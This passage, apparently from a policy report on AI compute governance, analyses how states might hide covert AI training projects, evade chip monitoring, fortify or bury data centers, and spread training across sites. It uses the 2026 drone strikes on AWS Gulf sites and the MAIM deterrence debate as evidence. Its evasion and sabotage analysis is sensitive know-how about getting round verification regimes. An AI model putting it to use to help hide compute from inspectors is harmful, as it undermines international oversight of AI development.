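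However, nobody has tracked 15.7 million chips to their destinations. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says its ownership figures come from sellers' financial reports, analysts' estimates and news stories. These show which companies probably bought the chips, but not where the chips are or who uses them. The unlisted owners include small cloud companies, government-backed projects and research laboratories, so most of their chips are probably in ordinary data centers.

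Smuggling shows that large numbers of chips can still go missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, despite US export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Court cases and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. US rules require exporters to trace the final users of these chips, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) says enforcement still has gaps among resellers and distributors.

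Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million missing chips as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Power use and visibility would probably limit a single site to fewer chips. At 1 kilowatt each, a million H100-equivalents need a gigawatt, which only the world's largest data centers use, and the cooling equipment would be easy to spot in satellite images. The chip count is more useful as a limit on the total across all hidden sites, including a project spread over many small ones.

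It is also more useful for enforcing an agreement than for planning an attack. A government that can show 200,000 chips are missing can accuse a rival of cheating or demand an inspection, but it can't bomb the chips without knowing where they are.

### What a hidden project loses by being small

A project that stays small enough to hide will fall behind its competitors. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained its 2025 model Grok 4 on the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The computing used for the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, a leading run two years later would need the equivalent of about 2.5 million. A hidden site that still had 100,000 would take 25 times as long to do the same training, or more than six years if the leading company took three months.

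A government that worked openly could build a much larger cluster. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimated in 2025 that a US national project could power a 7.4 GW cluster with gas plants already planned for 2027. That is 74 times the power of the 100 MW site.

#### The covert project in "AI 2040"

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, explored this handicap in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it published in 2026. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to move their AI chips into data centers that both can inspect, and they delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. *AI 2040: Plan A* also considers what would happen if one side secretly kept some chips.

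In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research and development, so the covert project has only about one two-hundredth of the computing that everyone else uses for research. The scenario predicts that the project will advance very slowly, because computing is a major driver of AI progress.

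The comparison makes the covert project look somewhat weaker than it is, because the world's research computing is divided among competing companies that repeat much of one another's work. If the largest company had a tenth of that computing, or 10 million H100-equivalents, it would still have 20 times as much as the covert project.

A supplement to the scenario estimates how many chips China could divert if it began preparing a year before the agreement. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a competent effort could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing (an 80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that the United States also carries out its side of the plan competently. If the world total were 200 million H100-equivalents, the range would be 200,000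 to 2.8 million. The median estimate is 1.5 million, three times the size of the project in the scenario, and doesn't account for the chance of later detection.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, gives a similar estimate in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He says the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

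These estimates depend on a good deal of judgment. The team that made them says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and are still very uncertain. The estimates also assume an agreement under which each country helps the other find chips. A government that had to rely on spying could miss more of them.

Even 500,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide in one place. At the efficiency Epoch AI forecasts for Omaha in 2028, they would use about 220 MW, far above the level at which satellites normally find a data center. The authors are very confident that no covert project would remain by 2040 in their scenario, because lie detectors and methods of checking AI work would have improved. They are less sure without those improvements, but still think somebody would very likely detect a project of this size.

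#### When small is enough

A hidden project's handicap depends on how much computing everyone else is using. In the scenario, legal computing keeps growing, so the hidden share matters less over time. If an agreement instead shut down most of the world's AI chips, a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips might be the most powerful left. A strict ban therefore needs better detection than an agreement that lets monitored projects continue.

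How hard an AI project is to hide also depends on its purpose. A project that already has the weights of a leading model can skip the most expensive training and use its chips to run the model. A small hidden site might be enough to run a stolen model for cyberattacks or weapons research, even if it were too small to train a competitive successor.

### Do better algorithms make hiding easier?

Several critics of *AI 2040* think limits on computing power will eventually fail because researchers will learn to train capable AI with much less of it. One objected in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement that a sufficiently efficient algorithm might make AI superhuman even on modest hardware.

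Some evidence suggests that important research needs few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Barnett, which found that researchers had developed about half of the techniques behind two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less than 8 H100-equivalents. Eight H100s would use roughly 8 kilowatts, less than a single rack in an ordinary data center. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster this small.

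But a technique developed on a few chips may still need many chips to produce a powerful model. Scher notes that many ideas work well in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones. A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefits of several of the most important techniques depend on the scale of training. Researchers who can't run large experiments will therefore have trouble telling which of their ideas are worth pursuing.

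Better algorithms help a hidden project catch up only if its rivals can't use them. If a published technique halves the computing needed for a task, both the hidden project and its rivals can do twice as much, and a 200-to-1 disadvantage stays the same. To overcome it with algorithms alone, the hidden project would need secret methods 200 times as efficient as everyone else's. It would have to halve the computing required between seven and eight times, without its much larger rivals finding any of the same improvements.

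This answer addresses the danger that a hidden project will overtake the open ones, but not the danger that it will reach some fixed level of ability, such as being able to design a biological weapon. A rival's much larger project would not make a hidden project with that ability any less dangerous. If reaching that level takes 1 million H100-equivalents today and the requirement halves every year, it will take fewer than 8,000 after seven years, which would use less than 8 MW even with today's chips.

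The critics are therefore right about the long run. Alexander agrees that monitoring would become unreliable once hardware as modest as a university's could train a dangerous model, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail before other parts of an agreement. The scenario tries to delay this by slowing research on algorithms while letting computing power grow, because hidden projects can copy ideas more easily than they can obtain chips, but nobody knows how long that would work.

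### A known building with an unknown project

A government could run a secret AI project in part of a publicly known data center instead of a secret building. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Omaha site has the computing power of 199,000 H100s, so a project using the equivalent of 100,000 would take up about half of a site that size. The project would need no new construction or cooling equipment, and the site's power use might hardly change.

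Outsiders already struggle to find out who uses large data centers for ordinary commercial work. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from other companies, and Epoch AI says the arrangement for a particular site is often secret. It lists Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user of the Omaha site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates the total computing available to five leading developers, mostly from financial filings and their disclosures about power use, but those totals would not reveal one unusual project inside a company.

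Intercepted communications may not help much either. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that most of the traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the data center. Traffic with the outside world is small and irregular by comparison.

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because nuclear work leaves physical traces. They can test dust from an enrichment plant for highly enriched uranium. A chip that has trained a dangerous model looks the same as one that has trained a translation program, so inspectors of AI sites would have to check the work itself, for example by measuring the chips' power use and network traffic or by rerunning samples of the work the owner declared. Koopmanschap and Barten think such methods could eventually be good enough at sites that inspectors can enter, since inspectors could shut a site down if doubts remained. But the owner has to let them in, and as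 Coe and Vaynman found with weapons sites, an inspection can reveal secrets or help an adversary plan an attack.

Hiding only a data center's purpose protects it less against a preventive strike than hiding the building. The rival knows where the data center is and may attack it for what it could be used to do, as Israel did at Osirak. The protection comes mainly from the number of possible targets. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, and many of them served large numbers of ordinary customers. A rival that didn't know which one held the project would have to find an informant, or bomb several and accept the harm to their other users.

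### Researchers as a signature

That person could be one of the project's researchers. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance leading AI systems. An intelligence agency could keep track of many of them. It might notice if a group of well-known researchers stopped publishing or left their jobs without an obvious destination, much as Flyorov noticed in 1942 that physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

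Scher lists whistleblowers first among the ways to find a covert project. A reward program could follow that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone exposing a secret government project would risk much more than these whistleblowers do, so Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. International inspectors could also interview researchers, just as the treaty banning chemical weapons lets them interview staff at chemical plants.

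It is hard to predict how well this would work. If 1,000 people kept a project secret for five years, the chance of an inside leak under Grimes's model would be about 2 percent at his lowest leak rate and 66 percent at his highest. Rewards might raise the rate, and fear of punishment might lower it. A smaller data center also employs fewer people, so it tends to be harder to detect through insiders as well as through physical signs.

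An agreement that made advanced AI research illegal could reduce the number of people willing to do it. Scher guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate also applies mainly to companies and individuals who fear the law. Researchers on a secret project for their own government might expect protection, or have no choice.

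AI systems may make human researchers a less useful clue to a covert project. These systems already do a growing share of the work at leading AI companies, and Scher expects them to do much more of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. A covert project could then need only a few trusted people. But AI systems need chips to run on, so a project that replaced a large staff with them would have fewer people who might talk but more power use and heat to hide.

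## Burying or fortifying AI data centers

A government that cannot hide a large data center can try to build one that survives an attack. Most data centers today would not survive, because they are ordinary commercial buildings. In March 2026 a few Iranian drones put several of them out of action.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Iranian drones attacked data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, on 1 March 2026. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly and that another came down close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. AWS reported damage to the structures and power supply, as well as water damage from firefighting. The guards, fences and cameras at its sites could keep out intruders but couldn't stop drones.

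AWS had backups for these sites. It divides each region into at least three "availability zones", which are separate sites within 100 kilometers of each other that can take over one another's work. But the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, and the remaining one could not carry the load (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*).

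Backups like these protect well against accidents, which rarely happen in two places at the same time. If each zone had a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month, independently of the others, at least two of the three would fail together about once every 280 years. But an attacker can choose to hit two on the same day, and drones that can cross the Persian Gulf can reach sites 100 kilometers apart.

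Several large banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem had outages. Customers with backups elsewhere could move their work to another region, but the law required some banks and government agencies to keep their data inside the country, so they had to wait.

AWS kept lengthening its estimate of the repair time. It first expected to restore connections within several hours, then said recovery would take at least a day (404 Media, *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*). It later extended the estimate to several months (Developing Telecoms, *AWS says restoring UAE and Bahrain cloud regions will ‘take several months’*). On 15 September, AWS said it could not recover data stored only in one of the UAE zones or only in Bahrain. It was replacing the equipment but gave no date for reopening (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit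 By Iran Strikes*).

The March drones may not have caused all the losses in Bahrain. They damaged one site there, but InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) says the final damage covered several zones. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles hit Bahrain months after the drones. The UAE is better evidence of what drones alone can do. One of the two zones they hit there permanently lost data.

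Most AWS customers eventually restarted elsewhere from backups. A large AI project would find that harder. It could copy its weights to another country in advance, but it would also need tens of thousands of spare AI chips there, and companies already compete for every chip they can get.

Iran next threatened an AI project directly. In April its armed forces published a video with a map of Stargate UAE, the data center that OpenAI and its partners are building near Abu Dhabi. The exact location was not public at the time, but two people familiar with the project confirmed it to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Small Wars Journal (2026) says Iran made the threat conditional on the United States bombing Iranian power and desalination plants.

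### MAIM and the case against burial

Some strategists want large AI projects to stay vulnerable. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, make this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals could use anything from covert cyberattacks to missiles. Expecting this, no state would make the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

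MAIM would be much weaker if a state could put its AI chips where no rival could reach them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that burying a data center would take three to five times as long as building it on the surface and would cost several hundred billion dollars. They add that a buried site would be hard to cool and expand, and that rivals could sabotage it during the long construction. They cite no source for the time or cost estimates.

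#### How much it would cost

The cost looks far too high if it means the extra cost of burial. Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* quotes more than $2,000 per square foot for new data centers in underground, nuclear-hardened bunkers in the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of floor space implies that the computers in a 1-gigawatt (GW) data center would need about 200,000 square meters (2.15 million square feet). A bunker of that size would cost $4.3 billion at $2,000 per square foot.

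Stargate UAE, also 1 GW, will cost about $30 billion with its chips. At the quoted price, a bunker would add at most about 14 percent, and less after subtracting the cost of the surface building it replaced. That price comes from a man who sells bunker space, and a hall deep under granite could cost several times as much. Even at four times the price, the bunker would cost $17 billion. The total could plausibly reach several hundred billion dollars only for a project of around 10 GW, and most of that would go to chips the owner would have to buy anyway.

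#### How long it would take

Newer chips make the digging easier because they need less floor space. A rack that uses 100 kilowatts takes up about 3 square meters, including its share of the aisles, so 10,000 racks, enough for 1 GW, need about 30,000 square meters. Doubling that to leave room for pumps and electrical equipment gives 60,000. If the halls are 6 meters high, crews have to remove 360,000 cubic meters of rock, compared with 1.2 million for older chips. China removed 1.5 million cubic meters at its plant near Fuling, which took about eight years.

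One crew advancing at the rate in the earlier tunnel example would remove 192 cubic meters a day. Ten crews working in different places could dig out the dense version in just over six months and the older one in about 21 months. They would first need access tunnels, and afterward would have to line the halls and install everything. One to three extra years seems a reasonable guess for a rich state in a hurry.

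The claim that construction would take three to five times as long implies a larger delay. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that an AI data center in the United States typically takes 24 months from approval to first operation. Three to five times that would be six to ten years, a delay of four to eight years. Two underground projects give the claim some support. Messerschmitt's plant at Kematen was still unfinished after five times as long as the company's forest factory took to build, and Iran's Pickaxe Mountain was not operating after nearly six years. But Germany was short of labor and materials, and Iran has been under sanctions and had less reason to hurry than a state in an AI race would have.

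#### Underground data centers that already exist

Companies have put data centers in old mines, bunkers and caves in the United States, Europe and China, but none is close to the size of the largest AI sites. Iron Mountain runs a roughly 15-megawatt (MW) data center in a former limestone mine in Pennsylvania. Tencent dug tunnels into a hill in China's Guizhou province, creating about 30,000 square meters of space for up to 300,000 servers, which would use 90 MW at 300 watts each. The operator of Norway's Lefdal mine, which is cooled with water from a fjord, has advertised room for about 200 MW.

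Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that a single American site will have 5.1 million H100-equivalents by late 2028. At the efficiency Epoch AI expects at Omaha that year, that much computing power would use about 2.2 GW, or eleven times Lefdal's advertised capacity. Lefdal's owners also started with large halls that miners had already dug, beside an excellent source of cooling water. A state would have few places that good for a much larger site.

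### Getting the heat out

Cooling is the strongest argument against burial. Rock conducts heat poorly, so a buried 1 GW site would have to send nearly 1 GW of heat out through pipes or tunnels. If it could not, the chips would have to shut down within minutes.

Air could not carry the heat away from a buried 1 GW site. A cubic meter of air absorbs about 18 kilojoules when it warms by 15°C, so the site would need about 55,000 cubic meters of air per second. A tunnel 6 meters wide and 8 meters high can carry about 480 cubic meters per second if the air moves at 10 meters per second. The site would need about 115 such tunnels to bring air in and another 115 to take it out.

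Cooling with water takes a much smaller flow because each cubic meter absorbs about 42 megajoules as it warms by 10°C. The site would need 24 cubic meters a second, which a pipe a little over 3 meters across could carry. That pipe and another for the return flow would fit in one or two ordinary tunnels.

But the water then has to be cooled, and the equipment for that has to be outside. A 1 GW site would need about 33 cooling towers like those at Google's Omaha site, and they can't be sealed inside a mountain because they need open air to work. A site that used a river or the sea instead would need large intakes, and the warm water it discharged would be easy to see with a heat-sensing camera.

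Cold water stored underground could get a site through only a short interruption in cooling. If the water can warm by 30°C before it is too hot to use, absorbing one day's heat from a 1 GW site takes about 690,000 cubic meters. Digging that reservoir could be a bigger job than digging the computer halls. A 10 MW site would need only 6,900 cubic meters a day, so burial suits small projects much better than large ones.

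Electricity is a similar problem. A few diesel generators inside the mountain could have powered Fordow, but a 1 GW site would need 500 generators of 2 MW each. At 40 percent efficiency, they would burn about 200 tanker loads of diesel a day and raise the total heat to be removed to 2.5 GW. Most large sites would therefore depend on power lines and transformers at the surface.

An attacker could still disable a buried data center, however deep its halls are, by destroying its transformers and cooling towers (a functional kill). But burial would protect the chips, which make up most of the cost and would probably be the hardest part to replace. An owner with spare transformers and cooling towers in storage might have the data center running again in weeks or months, but would have to buy a new cluster if the computer halls had burned.

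### What a delay costs

Delay hurts an AI project more than it hurt most nuclear programs, because competitors improve so quickly. Pilz and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the performance of the leading clusters had doubled about every nine months since 2019, and their power needs every year.

Current plans suggest a similar pace. OpenAI's Abilene site had about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips in December 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. At roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, that is 250,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI projects that the New Mexico site will have 5.1 million three years later, or 20 times as many, which is a doubling about every eight months.

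If the computing power of leading clusters doubles every nine months, a project that opens two years late would open when those clusters are 2^(24/9), or about 6.3, times as powerful as the one it had planned. The owner could narrow the gap by installing the newest chips on opening day, but would still have only the power and cooling planned when digging began.

| Extra construction time | Times behind, with the chips first planned | Times behind, with the newest chips but the original power supply |
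|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 | 2 |
| 2 years | 6.3 | 4 |
| 4 years | 40 | 16 |

These figures assume that the trend continues and that the owner starts digging only when it would otherwise have started an ordinary building. A government that dug large halls several years before it needed them would lose less time, though it would have to guess how much power and cooling to provide. It could also keep using surface sites while it dug.

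Delay costs money too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that each year's delay costs a 100 MW data center in the United States about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value, mostly because income arrives later. If the cost grows in proportion to size, a two-year delay at a 1 GW site would cost $11 billion, well over twice the $4.3 billion for the bunker. Their model describes commercial data centers and, as they acknowledge, depends on many uncertain assumptions, but it suggests that an owner should worry more about how long the digging takes than about the price of the bunker.

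A government expecting war might still accept the delay. Suppose a buried cluster is certain to survive but has one-sixth of the computing power of a surface cluster. If the government wants the most computing power on average after an attack, burial is worthwhile only when the surface cluster has less than a one-in-six chance of surviving. If it mainly wants to avoid ending up with nothing, it might choose burial even when the surface cluster has a much better chance than that, especially if it expects the war to destroy its rivals' clusters too.

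### Cheaper protection at the surface

Owners can protect a data center against small weapons without putting it underground. The Nightly's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* reports an estimate that features such as perimeter walls and protection for the servers add 5 to 7 percent to the cost. The estimate comes from a company that sells blast-proof panels, so it may be too low. Such measures could stop fragments, and perhaps a small drone, but not a one-ton guided bomb. Whether they are worthwhile depends on who is likely to attack.

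The UAE had planned a single 5 GW campus covering 26 square kilometers near Abu Dhabi, with Stargate UAE as its first gigawatt. Reuters' sources say the first phase will continue with some added protection, while the rest will probably be split among several places around the country. Officials are considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, extra power and cooling systems, and some underground buildings. They may put the most sensitive facilities, such as those holding military data, inside mountains in the north and northeast.

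This division of work makes sense because storing military records takes far less power and cooling than a large training run. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to a decision, or how much time and money it would add. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is progressing as planned.

### An agreement not to fortify

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states reach formal understandings not to fortify their AI data centers. They base this on the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defenses against each other's missiles. The idea was that neither side would start a nuclear war if it could not protect itself from retaliation. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

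The comparison has a weakness. The ABM Treaty left cities exposed, but both sides could still strike back with protected missiles, such as those on submarines. Under MAIM, the AI project itself is exposed. Destroying a rival's data center removes the threat it poses, so a state has more to gain from attacking first than it did in the Cold War.

#### What rivals can see

Critics doubt that a state would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states could miss a rival's breakthrough or attack in response to one that had not happened. A satellite can show that a data center is running, but not whether the model inside is about to surpass human researchers, which even the project's own staff may not know.

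In reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja in AI Frontiers, argues that most AI companies are easy to spy on because their security is remarkably lax. That may be true today, but companies and governments have strong reasons to improve security, so lasting deterrence cannot depend on weak security.

An agreement about fortification would be easier to check than one about capabilities. Excavating a 1 GW site would produce 45,000 to 150,000 truckloads of spoil, assuming the same truck size as before, and the finished site would still need cooling equipment outside. A state could hide a small bunker or use an old mine, but it could hardly bury one of the world's largest clusters without anyone noticing.

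#### Whether the threat is believable

The motive for an attack is easy to understand. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi writes that superintelligence threatens the power of every state not developing it, even if it poses no danger to humanity. Hendrycks and Khoja say that once a rival came close to superintelligence, a government could easily justify sabotage to audiences at home and abroad.

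But an attack can be justifiable and still be dangerous. The United States and China, which have the leading AI projects, both have nuclear weapons, whereas Iraq, Syria and Iran had none when other states bombed their nuclear sites. Iran's strikes on Amazon are only weak evidence for MAIM, because they happened during an existing war and hit American property in the Gulf, not in the United States. A cyberattack on a data center in Texas is much easier to imagine than a missile attack, and burying the data center would not protect it from a cyberattack.

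#### Whether it would prevent early strikes

The best argument for the agreement is that it could remove a rival's deadline for attacking. In the earlier example of a rival deciding whether to wait, the rival attacked at once only because a new shelter would soon have protected the program. It would have waited if the owner had credibly agreed not to build the shelter.

The agreement not to fortify data centers would not remove a second deadline for attacking, the moment the AI project succeeds. A rival that expects the project to reach superintelligence next year has reason to attack this year, even if the data center is unprotected. The agreement therefore helps most while superintelligence is still some way off, which is also when a state would find it easiest to break the agreement and start building underground.

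States would also have to decide what counts as fortification. The UAE wants walls and interceptors because of Iran, and few governments would leave a $30 billion site exposed to cheap drones just to reassure a superpower. The ABM Treaty allowed each side a small number of interceptors. An AI agreement could make a similar compromise by allowing protection against drones and terrorists but banning deep burial, which mainly protects against a major military power.

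The country in the lead may be unwilling to sign the agreement, because doing so would give its rivals a lasting ability to stop its project. It might accept if it also feared its rivals' projects, or thought it would lose its lead by burying its data centers. Even without an agreement, countries may keep large clusters on the surface to avoid the long delay of burying them, at least while the race is close.

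### Placing data centers abroad

Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend building data centers in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Remote sites make a threat to attack more believable, but they also remove one reason not to attack. So far, companies have chosen sites mainly by how quickly they can get power, which has led some to choose sites abroad.

The UAE is the main example. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data center there takes about 22 months from approval to first operation, two months less than in the United States and 20 months less than in Germany. They rank the UAE as the most profitable of the ten countries they studied, leaving the war aside. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for access to Nvidia's chips.

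The main objection to building data centers in the Gulf is that they have more potential attackers there than in the United States. Iran can reach Abu Dhabi with cheap drones, but it has no practical way to bomb Texas. The Stargate site in Abu Dhabi is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. The base may bring better air defenses to the area, but it also makes it a target for missiles. In a dispute, the host government could also cut off a site's power or seize its chips.

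Supporters can answer that the economic damage would be modest if the war ended soon. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' short-war scenario, construction in the UAE takes six months longer and costs 10 percent more, excluding computing equipment, and war insurance costs 0.5 percent of invested capital a year. Returns in the UAE then fall to 1.7 percent below those in the United States. In a longer war, with a year's delay, 20 percent higher construction costs and insurance at 1 percent, the UAE drops to sixth place, with returns 7.8 percent below those in the United States.

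Insurance could make the result much worse. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to 5 percent of the insured value, which is five times the rate in their worse scenario. At that price, covering all of Stargate UAE would cost $1.5 billion. The rate may have been a brief wartime peak, and an owner might insure only part of the site.

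The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* expects the Gulf states to continue anyway, because they need an economy that does not depend on oil. Their foreign tenants can go elsewhere. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the 5 GW campus but had not signed a lease by September 2026, more than a year after the announcement.

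## Spreading AI computing over many sites

Splitting the planned UAE campus among several sites would make it harder to destroy but could make it less useful for training large models, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly.

### Why training favors one place

In ordinary training, many groups of chips each hold an identical copy of the weights. Each group processes its share of a batch of data and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then combine their results, make the same small adjustment to every copy, and start on the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that the chips update one another several times a second. A group that finishes early has to wait for the slowest one.

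For a model with a trillion weights, stored at 2 bytes each, a full set of updates is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, which takes 160 seconds to send over a link that carries 100 gigabits per second. The chips may need only a few seconds to process a batch. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a very large run in which each batch takes 4.8 seconds. If two sites stopped to exchange updates over that link after every such batch, a run that would otherwise take 100 days would take more than nine years.

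Connections inside a data center are far faster. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's cluster in New Albany, Ohio, where a single chip can have a connection of 800 gigabits per second, eight times the capacity of the whole link in the example. The cluster has hundreds of thousands of chips in several linked buildings, and Meta plans to have about a million working in sync.

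Chips that work in lockstep also stop together. When Meta trained its Muse Wonder models, something interrupted the work about once every 47,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a run on 100,000 chips would have an interruption every 28 minutes. Repairs are easier when all the chips are in one place, which is one reason developers concentrate them, according to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

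### Linking large sites with fiber

A rich owner can build faster links between sites. Epoch AI worked out how to train a model with 72 trillion weights on 10 gigawatts of computing at 23 sites in the eastern United States. About 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber would connect the sites in a ring, and each link would carry 6 million gigabits per second. The sites could exchange updates in about 0.22 seconds after each 4.8-second batch. The run would take at most 5 percent longer than at a single site, and the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

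Companies already train models across more than one data center, though they seldom say how far apart the sites are. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, at multiple sites, according to DCD's *Training Google's Gemini*. OpenAI has confirmed using several clusters for GPT-4.5, according to the technical note *multicluster training*. In a test, Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to link sites in different regions.

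Companies that spread AI computing over many sites do so because they want more electricity than one place can supply, and any protection from attack is a side effect. Epoch AI expects them to keep choosing a single campus where they can, because long links between sites add points of failure and every site needs its own permits. A single campus can also use any future training method that needs faster communication.

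The 23-site network would not keep the project secret, because even its smallest site would use 300 megawatts (MW), about 30 times the size at which satellites reliably find data centers. But it would survive an attack better than a single campus. If bombs destroyed one site, the training run would stop, and the operators could restart it from the last saved weights on the other 22, with about 4 percent less computing on average. An attacker could also cut the fiber ring that connects the sites. One break would leave every site connected, but two would split the network into separate groups.

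### Exchanging updates less often

Another way to spread training is to communicate less. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Each site starts with the same weights, θ, and trains alone on its own data for a set number of steps. Site m ends up with slightly different weights, θₘ. With M sites, the average change is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

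Subtracting Δ from θ would give the plain average of all the sites' weights. DiLoCo also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which produces a better model. Every site then receives the new weights and starts the next round.

According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), sites can take up to 500 training steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality. At 4.8 seconds a step, 500 steps take 40 minutes, so a 160-second transfer adds less than 7 percent to the training time. Storing each weight change in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the transfer to 40 seconds. A later version of the method sends the changes in pieces while training continues, which can avoid most of the remaining delay.

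The newest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, no longer makes the sites wait for one another. A central program combines whatever updates have arrived, and a site that drops out can rejoin later. According to Douillard's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), Google used the method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In tests, training also continued after entire groups of chips were lost.

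In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a training run on 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. With the chips split into eight separate groups, the run spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for an ordinary run that could drop failed chips and continue. Bombing would differ from these random, temporary failures because it destroys many chips at once and permanently. Still, a method that can continue when a site drops out for technical reasons should also be able to continue when an enemy destroys one.

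#### What is lost

When sites train copies of a model separately, the copies diverge, and averaging their weights loses some of the training. Epoch AI estimates that a run split among eight sites needs about 1.5 times as much computing as a run at one site to produce an equally good model. If the extra computing needed keeps growing at the same rate, a run split among 10,000 sites would need six times as much as a run at one site.

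Google's results look better than this. With eight groups, models of up to 9 billion weights did about as well on standard tests as models trained in the ordinary way (64.1 and 64.4 percent in one comparison). Test scores can hide some wasted computing, since they often rise slowly as computing increases. The waste may shrink as models get larger, as Rahman assumes. Nobody has published a run big enough to show how much computing a leading model would waste.

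In the largest published run of this kind, volunteers trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion weights, over the internet in 2026. The run spent 94.5 percent of its time computing, so communication was not a serious obstacle. But it used less than a hundredth of the computing that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, a 2025 model. Epoch AI found that computing for internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. It doubts that volunteers will gather enough chips to catch up this decade, though a government could buy or seize them.

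To match a 1 GW data center with 10 MW sites small enough to hide, a government would need 100 sites if spreading the computing caused no loss of efficiency. If the loss grew at Epoch AI's rate, it would need about 305 sites, with three times the chips and electricity. Staffing one guard post at each site would then take about 1,500 people.

### What spreads easily

A finished model is much easier to spread across sites than the training run that made it. The trillion-weight model takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a single storage drive, and its owner could send a copy abroad in under three minutes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. The code that trains and runs the model takes up even less space.

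Running the model can also be spread over many sites. Each H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them can hold the weights, though a practical system needs some more for the computation. A group of chips in one city can answer questions without communicating with a group in another. If an attack destroys half the groups, the rest can keep working at the same speed, with half the total capacity.

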